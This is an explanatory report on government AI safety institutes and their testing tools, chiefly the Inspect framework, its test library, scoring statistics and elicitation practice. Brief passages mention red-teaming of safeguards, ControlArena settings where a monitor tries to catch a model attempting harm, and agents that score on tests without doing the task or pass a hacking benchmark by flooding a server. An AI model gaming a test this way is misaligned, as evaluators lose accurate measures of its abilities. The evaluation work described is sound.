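# Government-built safety tools for AI developers and outside auditors, and how far they are used

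## Government institutes and the tools they make

Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems, and some of these institutes publish the tools they build. The tools include software for running tests, ready-made tests, isolated computing environments, and written advice on method. Anyone can download most of them. AI companies can use them to test their own models before release, and outside auditors can use them to check what the companies report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, leads this work.

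### Why governments began building tests

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and launched AISI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the government's reasons for creating it. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider, including governments, could verify the results. The companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Some tests also need secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, and the government argued that only a state could run those. Ministers also needed to understand AI better because they might one day regulate it.

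Those reasons justify government testing of models better than they justify giving test software away. The founding paper says little about the latter beyond promising to share the Institute's work with the world and support more standardised testing. AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, gave a fuller argument a year later in *Our First Year*. Their staff had built a platform, Inspect, to run AISI's own tests quickly. They then made its code public so that safety researchers elsewhere could work faster too, and added dozens of tests on AISI's first anniversary. Publication also partly answers the complaint of 2023, because an outsider with the same software, the same test and access to the model can repeat a company's measurement.

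AISI's staff tested 16 models in that first year. Its next director, Beaumont (2025), put the total at more than 30 in *Our 2025 year in review*. No single test can show whether a model is dangerous, so the staff combine methods. They use automated question sets to quickly gauge what a model can do, and then specialists in a particular threat question it at length. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials, novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI model's help, and researchers measure whether the help improved their results.

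The government said from the start that AISI would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It also acknowledged that tests might not find the limits of what a model can do. A year later, Ilott and Leung said the tests are not "government safety certificates".

### The institutes and their mandates

AISI's functions are to test advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It is not a regulator. The hope in 2023 was that it could also act as a go-between for rival companies, since competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell one another directly.

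Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although NIST still writes CAISI in some announcements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mandate based on voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI has a more mixed brief than AISI. It leads unclassified tests for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but it also assesses rival countries' AI systems and represents American interests against foreign regulation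 that it considers burdensome.

CAISI is also much smaller. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report published by ABC News. By then it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. Its place in government was also unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials out of the Commerce Department, but noted that CAISI has a part in the administration's scheme for testing models before release. CAISI seems to have cut back more on publishing findings about named models than on guidance for testing them, since NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring uplift.

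Unlike the other institutes, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the office can request information from companies and impose sanctions under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its AI Safety Unit also does work like AISI's.

Japan, Canada and Singapore had their own institutes by mid-2024, and South Korea, France and Australia have since set up theirs. The institutes have broadly similar purposes but differ more in money, skills and access to models. They compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. The OECD article suggested shared technical tools as one way for less wealthy countries to catch up. Without free software from London, a small institute may be unable to test an advanced model at all.

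The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network now publishes guidance on testing. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network began, according to a 2026 survey by the Center for European Policy Analysis.

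### A model about to be released

Much of the vocabulary of testing is easiest to learn from a single case. Suppose a company has trained a model that can write and run computer code, and plans to release it next month. The company is a *frontier developer*, one of the few that train the most capable general-purpose models. Once its engineers connect the model to a command line and a web browser and let it work through many steps on its own, they have an *agent*.

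Before release, the company wants to know whether this agent could break into a computer network. An *evaluation* is a repeatable test that helps answer such a question. Here it might consist of 50 practice networks, each with a hidden password, scored by how many passwords the agent finds. Suppose it finds 12. A tester then rewrites the instructions, adds a tool for scanning networks and allows ten times as much computing, and the agent finds 23. This tuning is called *elicitation*. Without it, the company would have thought its model was about half as capable as it is.

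The practice networks run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where the agent's actions should not reach real systems. The test software records everything the model writes and does in a *transcript*. Passwords are easy to check by machine, but other results, such as whether a written attack plan would work, require judgement. Because there are thousands of these answers to mark, testers often use an *autograder*, a second AI model that scores the first one's work.

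The company also has *safeguards*, measures meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. For example, it may have trained the model to refuse to write malware and placed a filter in front of it. *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking these safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. Once the company's own engineers start using the agent on their internal code, a *monitor*, either a person or a program, watches what the agent does and can raise an alarm or step in. The company may then gather all of this into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. The setting matters because an agent that is safe enough for 200 engineers on a closed network may not be safe enough for the public.

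### Who runs the test

The same 50 practice networks can reach the coding model by different routes, and mixing up these routes causes a good deal of confusion about adoption.

In *internal use*, the developer's staff download a government tool and run it on their model. They have full access and decide what to publish. In *external use*, an *outside evaluator* runs the tool on a model it did not build. The evaluator might be a non-profit, a commercial assurance firm or a government institute, and it depends on the developer for access.

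Testing counts as government testing when a government body does it, whatever software it uses. As an outside evaluator, AISI may test a company's coding model with Inspect, its own tool, or with private tests that nobody else has. Either way, the company has given AISI access to a model without adopting any of its tools, and may never have installed AISI's code. A company might also use Inspect every day without ever giving AISI access to an unreleased model.

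Public announcements mostly concern access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing models before release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do. These arrangements don't show what software the three companies' own testers use.

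A company can benefit from AISI's findings without using its tools. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI did not need AISI's tools to make these fixes.

AISI's leaders claim that companies use its tools. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that other governments and some leading AI developers used Inspect, and Beaumont wrote a year later that governments, companies and academics around the world were using AISI's software. Neither statement names a company or gives a figure, and both come from AISI itself. A stricter standard is *documented use*, meaning use that the user has stated publicly or that its published code or reports show.

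### Six kinds of tool

Beaumont names four AISI products: Inspect, InspectSandbox, InspectCyber and ControlArena. These, together with test collections, statistical software and published guidance from NIST and the Network, cover most of what a tester of the coding model would need.

| Kind of tool | Its job in testing the coding model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Gives the model its tasks, records what it does and scores the result | Inspect (AISI) |
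| Test collections | Supply ready-made tasks, so that the tester need not write them | Inspect Evals (AISI and partners) |
| Isolation software | Creates the sandbox in which the model's code runs | InspectSandbox (AISI) |
| Analysis tools | Estimate how much uncertainty surrounds a score | HiBayES (AISI) |
| Red-teaming and monitoring resources | Provide staged settings in which a model may attempt harm and a monitor tries to catch it | ControlArena (AISI) |
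| Written guidance | Advises on how to design a test and report its results | Draft SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift (CAISI) |

These kinds of tools overlap. InspectCyber, for example, helps testers both write hacking tests and specify the sandbox each test needs.

The public tools are only part of what AISI has. Ilott and Leung describe some of its tools as proprietary and explain that AISI cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. CEPA's survey therefore overstates AISI's openness when it credits the institute with publishing its methods and findings through Inspect. An auditor who downloads everything AISI has published still cannot reproduce all of its work, especially its work on weapons.

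### Voluntary use and legal powers

Almost all of the published tools are free, but running them takes computing time and skilled staff. Using them is voluntary, and AISI cannot make a company use Inspect or hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill.

In 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's intention to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it more power and independence. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The lack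 of verification closely resembles the problem the government had cited to justify founding AISI.

On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out plans to consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as better reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and punish refusal. How far the powers would reach depends heavily on the secondary legislation.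 Even on Smith's reading, a developer ordered to test its coding model could presumably use its own software instead of Inspect.

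## Building and running a test with Inspect

Inspect is a free Python package. A tester describes an evaluation in a short file, chooses a model and runs the evaluation with one command. Inspect then sends each item to the model, runs any tools the test allows, scores the answers and writes a log.

AISI made Inspect's code public in May 2024. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped Inspect could be "a building block for AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. Until then, organisations had mostly written their own testing code, even for *benchmarks*, the published tests whose scores people compare across models. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that keeping such code inside separate organisations duplicated work and meant that nobody outside reviewed it. AISI's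 *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone who supplies it with a test of autonomous behaviour to build the test in Inspect.

### Dataset, solver, tools and scorer

In the terms of the manual, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The *dataset* is a table with one row per item. Each row has an input, which is the prompt, and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking the response. In one sample item from the manual, the input is a question about how to store passwords securely, and the target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt.

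The *solver* is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The simplest one sends the prompt and keeps the reply. For an agent, the solver is a loop in which the model decides what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it submits an answer.

*Tools* are functions that the model may call. Inspect comes with several, including a command line, a Python interpreter and web search, and testers can write more. A model only produces text, so when it writes a request for a tool, Inspect runs the function and passes the output back. MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments, has an Inspect extension whose documentation includes an example in which the model must use a calculator to compute 47 × 89, and the target is 4183. The scorer only compares the answer with the target, so a model that did the multiplication without the calculator would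 also get full marks, and a tester would have to read the transcript to see whether it used the tool.

The *scorer* grades the answer. It may look for an exact string, check a multiple-choice letter or pass the answer to an autograder, which by default is the model under test. In a comparison of two models, each would then grade its own answers, so a careful tester specifies the same autograder for both.

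### One item from prompt to score

Suppose the company with the coding model wants to know how much better that model is at hacking than last year's. Its testers write 40 challenges. In each, the agent must find a flag, a string of text hidden on a small Linux machine. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so the testers set each challenge to run three times. These repeated runs are called *epochs* in Inspect. That makes 120 attempts per model, or 240 for the two models.

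In item 17 the prompt describes a web server that stores invoices and asks for the flag. The target is the flag itself. At the start of the first run, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, copies in the item's files and sends the new model the prompt, along with descriptions of the command line and Python tools. The agent lists the files, finds a database password in a settings file, opens the database and submits the flag. The scorer finds the target in the submission and gives 1. (It would also give 1 to a submission of fifty guesses, if one of them were right.)

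In the second run the agent never opens the settings file. It tries to guess the password until it reaches the testers' cap of 30 messages, and scores 0. Testers can also cap time, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or cost. The agent succeeds in the third run.

The *attempts* setting is easy to confuse with epochs. It lets an agent submit again within the same run after a wrong answer. A test with three attempts is therefore easier than a test with one, and two teams that set it differently can get different scores from the same model.

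Item 17 now has scores of 1, 0 and 1, which Inspect has to combine into one number. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists several rules for doing this. The default is the mean, which is 0.67. Another rule requires at least one success in three, so item 17 gets 1. This rule suits a test concerned with attackers, who may need the agent to succeed only once. A stricter rule requires all three attempts to succeed, so item 17 gets 0. It suits a security team that relies on the agent every night and needs it to succeed every time.

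These rules apply only to the score itself. If a scorer also records something in the accompanying notes, such as how many commands the agent used, Inspect keeps the value from the first run and drops the others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns contributors about this, because a statistic calculated from the notes would be wrong and no error message would appear.

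### Comparing the two models

Suppose the new model succeeds in 72 of its 120 attempts over the whole test (60%) and the old one in 60 (50%). With only 40 items, the gap could be due to chance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) gives two ways to check.

The simpler method treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. If each model's item scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.42, the standard error of each model's average is 0.42/√40 = 0.066, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.066² + 0.066²) = 0.094. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap of 0.10, so it runs from −0.08 to 0.28. The interval includes negative values, so by this method the new model might be worse.

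Both models attempted the same 40 items, and an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The paired method uses this by subtracting the old model's score from the new model's on each item and calculating the standard deviation of the 40 differences. If that is 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√40 = 0.047, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19. The interval only just excludes zero, so the same 240 attempts now provide slim evidence that the new model scores higher.

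Abbas and colleagues offer a way to check whether three runs were enough. They divide the average variance between runs of the same item by the number of runs, then compare the result with the variance between items' average scores. When the first figure is much smaller than the second, more repeats add little. For the new model, the figures would be about 0.095/3 = 0.03 and 0.18, so the testers would measure its score more precisely by writing new challenges than by rerunning the old ones.

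### What a second team can reproduce

Inspect writes one log for each model's run through the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, the log identifies the dataset and its items, the model and its settings, the number of epochs and every limit. It also records the software package versions and the exact version of the test's code. It then has an entry for each of the 120 attempts, with the full conversation, tool calls and their outputs, the score, and any error or limit that ended the attempt.

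An outside evaluator who receives this file can rescore all 120 attempts with a different scorer, or combine the scores by a different rule, without access to the model. The evaluator can also read the second run of item 17 and see that the agent reached its message limit. If 20 of the 48 failures ended that way, the company's figure of 60% probably understates what its model can do.

An evaluator who has access can repeat the test. One command, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, turns a log into a settings file, and a second reruns the test from that file. The evaluator also needs the test's code and the items. If the company's testers changed the code without saving a version, the log shows that there were changes but does not contain them. Even a faithful repeat may not give exactly 72 successes, because the model's behaviour varies.

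The log helps the company too. If the connection fails after 90 attempts, its testers can usually keep those 90 and pay only for the remaining 30. If they find that an autograder made a mistake, they can correct the score, and Inspect records the original value, the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. This history only covers changes made with Inspect's own score-editing function. A person can alter the file in other ways, so an evaluator who distrusts a company would still want to rerun part of the test.

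Recording the software version matters because Inspect changes often. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. One fixed two scorers that had given perfect marks whenever the target came out as an empty string. Another corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, and the developers warned that scores on those tests might change. If a team reruns an old test on a newer version and gets a different score, it has to rule out such causes before attributing the difference to the model.

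Until a release on 28 October, anyone auditing another person's log could end up running code chosen by the sender, because recomputing the log's results could load files that the log named. Inspect now loads those files only if the user declares the log trustworthy.

### Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests

Most testers start with existing tests instead of writing their own. AISI launched a collection of them, Inspect Evals, in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The collection began with dozens of published benchmarks rewritten to run in Inspect and now has more than 200. They include tests of coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, general knowledge and how well safeguards hold up.

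A tester installs the collection and runs a test by name. For example, `inspect eval inspect_evals/agent_bench_os --model` followed by a model's name runs part of AgentBench, a benchmark for agents. This part has 26 items in the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* listing. Adding `--epochs 3` runs each item three times. Allaire noted that agent benchmarks had previously been slow and complicated to set up.

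Many contributors are volunteers. Abbas and colleagues, who maintained the collection for Arcadia Impact, organised them into five-week groups of five to ten engineers under a project manager. Each volunteer writes a plan, has it reviewed by the manager and another volunteer, and then converts a benchmark from its published paper. Volunteers check one another's work in pairs. Someone also reads the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person can complete the items, because a broken tool makes a model look weaker than it is.

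In the last check, the volunteer runs a leading model on the converted test and expects a score within 5% of the published one. Bigger gaps are fairly common, often because details such as the model's exact settings were never published. To save money, volunteers often run only 10–20% of the items, or as many as they can for $100.

Those two rules don't work very well together. If a model's true score on a large benchmark is 60%, its score on a sample of 100 questions will be off by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time, just by chance. So a correct conversion will quite often fail the check, and one with a modest error can pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and may miss rare but important cases.

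### Problems that users reported

In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to keep the collection running, and described what users had told its staff, including detailed feedback from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Some tests crashed. Worse, others failed without anyone noticing, because a tool was set up badly or a model had found a way to score points without doing the task. Some of the original datasets contained errors. Tests also depend on other people's software, and some stopped working when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, updated one of its packages. Users responded by checking the tests themselves, repeating work that a shared collection was meant to save.

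These complaints appeared in a request for money, so the writers had a reason to dwell on problems that money would fix. But the writers were staff of government institutes, and their complaints match what Abbas and colleagues had written a few months earlier about buggy original code and missing details. Much of the trouble began with the benchmarks, because researchers write benchmark code to support a paper and few have a reason to maintain it for someone else's pre-release tests.

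The maintainers were also short of staff. Arcadia Impact had asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to pay for the equivalent of three full-time people and got funding for 1.2. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to answer most bug reports and contributions promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. Donors provided the $50,000. AI coding agents have since taken over part of the checking, and AISI's contributor pages now provide step-by-step quality checks for them to follow.

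Sharing a collection of tests also spreads its mistakes. A fault in Inspect Evals, such as a faulty scorer, can affect the results of AISI, a company and the company's auditor at once, and their matching scores would seem to confirm each other. Abbas and colleagues list this among the risks of their own project.

### The Engineering Playbook

Someone with a laptop can run a short question-and-answer test in an afternoon. Running 240 hacking attempts safely, and repeating them every week on models that cost money to use, takes a lot of engineering around Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* says this work is rarely written down and that each new team has had to invent it for itself. The Playbook, published in June 2026, sets out AISI's own approach and divides the work into five layers.

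| Layer | What it provides | Problem for a team starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect and the tests that run in it | Results from different models and teams are hard to compare or repeat |
| Isolate | Sandboxes whose strength matches the risk of the test | An agent may run harmful code on the team's own machines |
| Connect | A shared gateway between researchers and the companies that supply models | Nobody can see who sent what to which model, or what it cost |
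| Run | The researcher's machine, data, computing power and a way to put finished applications into use | Each researcher builds a different working setup |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download | The biggest downloadable models don't fit on ordinary hardware |

A gateway in the Connect layer gives a team one place to set spending limits and keep records. If each researcher instead has their own password for a model supplier, an agent left running over a weekend could use up a month's budget, and the team might be unable to tell an auditor which prompts had gone to an unreleased model.

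Teams can use individual components. AISI has published the code for some and only descriptions of others, so a small institute would still have to build a good deal. The Scale layer will help the fewest teams because it assumes access to a supercomputer. For a new team with two engineers, the list of components may be the most useful part, since they can use it to check for anything they have forgotten before it leads to a problem with an agent or an unexpected bill.

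### Who maintains Inspect and how others extend it

AISI develops Inspect jointly with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. Allaire was on AISI's technical staff when Inspect Evals came out in 2024. Meridian also makes many of the add-ons, including Inspect Scout, which searches transcripts for problems, and a program for running large batches of tests. At AISI, the Core Technology team does this work, and its engineers add features to the sandbox software and host open-weight models, according to the institute's job advertisement *Software Engineer*. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, up from about 50 in November 2024.

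Outsiders can also add to Inspect without changing its code or getting approval from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Extensions* describes five things they can supply: connections to models, sandboxes, storage systems, *approvers* that allow or block an agent's tool calls, and *hooks* that run extra code at set moments, such as the end of an attempt. The developer puts the extension in an ordinary Python package and adds an entry to the package's settings that identifies it as an Inspect extension. Once a tester installs the package, Inspect finds the entry and loads the extension.

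A developer can use Inspect to test an unreleased model even if the model is reachable only from inside the company's network, by a method that no public software supports. An engineer there can write a small connector with one essential function, which translates Inspect's messages into the model's format and translates the reply back. The engineer can then try every test in Inspect Evals on that model. The company can keep both the connector and the scores in-house, so AISI would have no way of knowing about the tests.

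Hooks are useful to organisations that want to keep records. A company can require a particular hook, such as one that copies every result to a central database, and Inspect will report an error at startup on any machine that lacks it.

The UK AI Security Institute's gallery of Inspect extensions includes Petri, Anthropic's software for testing how models behave in automatically generated scenarios, and Docent, the research organisation Transluce's tool for searching transcripts. Extension developers have to keep up with changes to Inspect. For example, the 28 October release changed how sandboxes read and write files, for security reasons, and everyone who maintained a sandbox extension had to update it.

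### Other test software

AI companies and their suppliers publish similar software that does much of the same arithmetic. Like Inspect, NeMo Evaluator, from the chip maker NVIDIA, can estimate the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If a model has succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three successes in eight runs, the estimated chance that four tries include a success is 1 − 5/70, or 93%. NeMo Evaluator also sorts failures into categories automatically, so a tester can separate a model's mistakes from failures caused by a crashed server.

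Microsoft's Vally is aimed more at people who want to deploy an agent. *Scoring Functions* explains that Vally estimates the chance that all *k* trials succeed by raising the success rate to the power *k*. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. By the same formula, item 17, which succeeded in two of three runs, would have a 30% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

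Scoring is therefore a weak reason to choose Inspect over the NVIDIA and Microsoft tools. Better reasons are its large stock of tests and its logs, which another team can open, rescore and use to rerun a test. Outside evaluators have another reason to prefer Inspect, because NVIDIA sells chips to the companies they examine and Microsoft builds its own models.

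## Choosing tests and drawing out what a model can do

Inspect runs a badly chosen test as smoothly as a good one, so an evaluator first has to decide what to measure and under what conditions. Two official guides cover these decisions for *automated evaluations*, in which software, often an autograder, marks the answers.

CAISI's staff wrote the American guide, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff at AI developers, at companies that deploy AI and at outside evaluators. CAISI released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and no final version seems to have followed. The other guide, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, came out in July 2026 and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It builds on the American draft,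 so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. The Network's earlier list of agreed practices also reflected much of CAISI's work, by CAISI's own account in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

### Deciding what to measure

The evaluator begins by writing down the purpose of the test. Suppose the company with the coding model will delay its release if the agent can break into a small firm's network without expert help. A tester who skips writing down the purpose might run 40 beginners' puzzles and report a score of 90%, and the managers still wouldn't know whether the agent can get into a real network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle who will use the result and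 which results would change what that person does next.

The evaluator next defines what is being measured, which both guides call the *construct*. "Hacking ability" is too loose. A usable definition might be the share of unpatched web servers, of the kinds small firms use, from which the agent can steal a file within two hours without human help. That definition leaves out tricking employees by email, and the evaluator should say so. The Network also advises measuring different skills separately. An agent may be poor at finding weaknesses but very good at exploiting them, and a single combined score would hide how useful it is to a criminal who already knows where the weakness is.

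CAISI's staff found a gap of this kind in their own use of CVE-Bench, a benchmark meant to test whether an agent can exploit a particular known flaw in a server. Their instructions had never said that the agent must use that flaw, so an agent could pass without that skill by overwhelming the server with traffic. NIST has published a new rule that counts such an attempt as a failure.

When marking is automated, a tester in a hurry may be tempted to measure only what a machine can mark, such as the number of captured flags, and ignore the quality of attack plans. The Network wants evaluators to justify using automatic marking and to compare a sample of the machine's marks with human ones.

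### Surveying the tests that exist

Inspect and Singapore's test software, Moonshot, both come with many ready-made tests. For each test they are considering, evaluators should write down what it is supposed to measure, read some of its items, and work out whether it measures that skill directly or only something related. For example, a quiz about network security is related to hacking, but a model could do well on it and still be unable to break into a system.

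A test can also be too easy. It is *saturated* when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. If last year's model captures 38 of 40 flags and the new one captures 39, the company learns almost nothing about how much more capable the new one is. This has begun to happen to AISI's own collection of short hacking tasks, where staff found some of the latest models at the limit of what the tasks could measure. A test that is too hard also fails to separate models, since two that both score zero may still differ widely in ability. Scores from human experts help a reader judge whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive.

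*Contamination* means that a model saw the test, or something very like it, during training. If the coding model memorised the answers to ten of 40 challenges and can solve half of the other 30, it will score 25 out of 40, or 63%, even though its real success rate on new challenges is 50%. The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. However, outsiders cannot check private tests for mistakes. An auditor with a modest budget could use a public test from Inspect Evals for the main result and write a few dozen private items as a check. A large gap between the two scores would suggest contamination.

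### Identical conditions or the best conditions

The evaluator then designs the *protocol*, the full procedure for the test, including the prompts, tools, limits and marking. The Network gives three principles: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. Comparability and realism often conflict.

Suppose the company compares its coding model with a rival's. Its engineers test both models with the prompt they wrote for their own, which scores 60%, while the rival model scores 45%. An engineer then rewrites the prompt in the format that suits the rival model, and its score rises to 58%. The first comparison shows which model does better with the original prompt, but it badly understates what the rival model can do.

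The Network recommends always marking models the same way, but letting prompts and settings differ when the purpose is to find out what each model can do. This seems right, but evaluators must then equalise effort, which is harder. Engineers who spend two weeks tuning their own model and an afternoon on a rival's will probably get a result that flatters their own. The Network therefore advises evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

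AISI has used both approaches. To estimate how fast hacking ability is growing, it gives every model the same simple agent program and the same cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Its staff acknowledge that this understates what the models can do. They accept this because it keeps the results comparable, and because success rates without the cap were so high that their usual measure stopped working. In other tests, they allow 100 million tokens.

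Test conditions sometimes differ unintentionally. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, with internet access. Its staff did not learn that other evaluators ran it offline until they read those evaluators' published transcripts. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

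Princeton University researchers objected in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the American draft neglects reliability. They noted that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail the same tasks every time, which an engineer can work around, or fail different ones on each run, which an engineer can't. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They wanted the principles of protocol design to include reliability, along with repeated runs and reworded prompts. The Network did not add reliability in July, but it referred evaluators of agents to the Princeton group's research.

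### Elicitation experiments

Evaluators may reword prompts or give the model tools. They may also have the model break a task into steps, have it generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of it criticise one another. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

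AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. In outline, testers applying it to the coding model would first measure a baseline with a plain prompt and ordinary tools, so that they could tell what any later change achieved. They would choose how to analyse the results, then try the whole procedure in a small pilot. Next they would fix gross failures, such as a tool the agent keeps calling wrongly, and work through the known prompting techniques. Finally, they would write up everything in a standard format, including what didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

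The most serious mistake is to tune and measure on the same items. Suppose a tester runs 20 equally good prompts once each on the same 40 challenges. If the true success rate is 60% and run-to-run variation is as assumed earlier for this model, the best of the 20 will score about 69% by chance. The tester reports 69%, but the winning prompt falls back to 60% on fresh challenges.

The Network's remedy is to divide the items into three sets. Testers use two to five items for free experimentation, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, and they don't look at the final set until tuning is over. With 40 challenges, that might mean three, 28 and nine. If scores vary between challenges as much as they did in the earlier comparison, the 95% confidence interval for a result from nine challenges would extend about 27 percentage points either side, compared with 13 for all 40. The Network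 says its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. A company with only 40 challenges would do better to tune on published hacking challenges and save most of its own for the final measurement.

Some failures appear only in the final run. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. If a tool crashed, the evaluator may repair it and rerun the task, or even count the attempt as a success. If the agent chose a bad strategy, the failure counts as real, because tuning was the time to improve its strategy. The distinction is sensible, but it gives the evaluator considerable discretion, and a company that wanted its model to score low on hacking could call nearly every failure real.

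Testers must also record the settings, because many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and hosting companies may serve the same model in versions of different quality. If the coding model's safeguards make it refuse 15 of the 40 challenges, its score reflects its refusal training as well as its skill. Testers should leave safeguards on only if they want to know what the public will get.

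AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. A lone amateur might spend $20 and type simple prompts, while a well-funded group could build an elaborate system of agents. So the right amount of elicitation depends on which attackers the company is worried about.

### How much computing to allow

Testers usually cap how long an agent may work, mainly to save money. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because agents lost track of long tasks and extra tokens mostly didn't help.

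AISI and the security firm Irregular then tested much higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, covers models released before and during November 2025. Each organisation ran the models on some of its private hacking tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so that an agent can continue past the limit of its memory. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate of about five points per doubling, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

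AISI's staff saw a similar pattern on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. Results improved by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and did not level off. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

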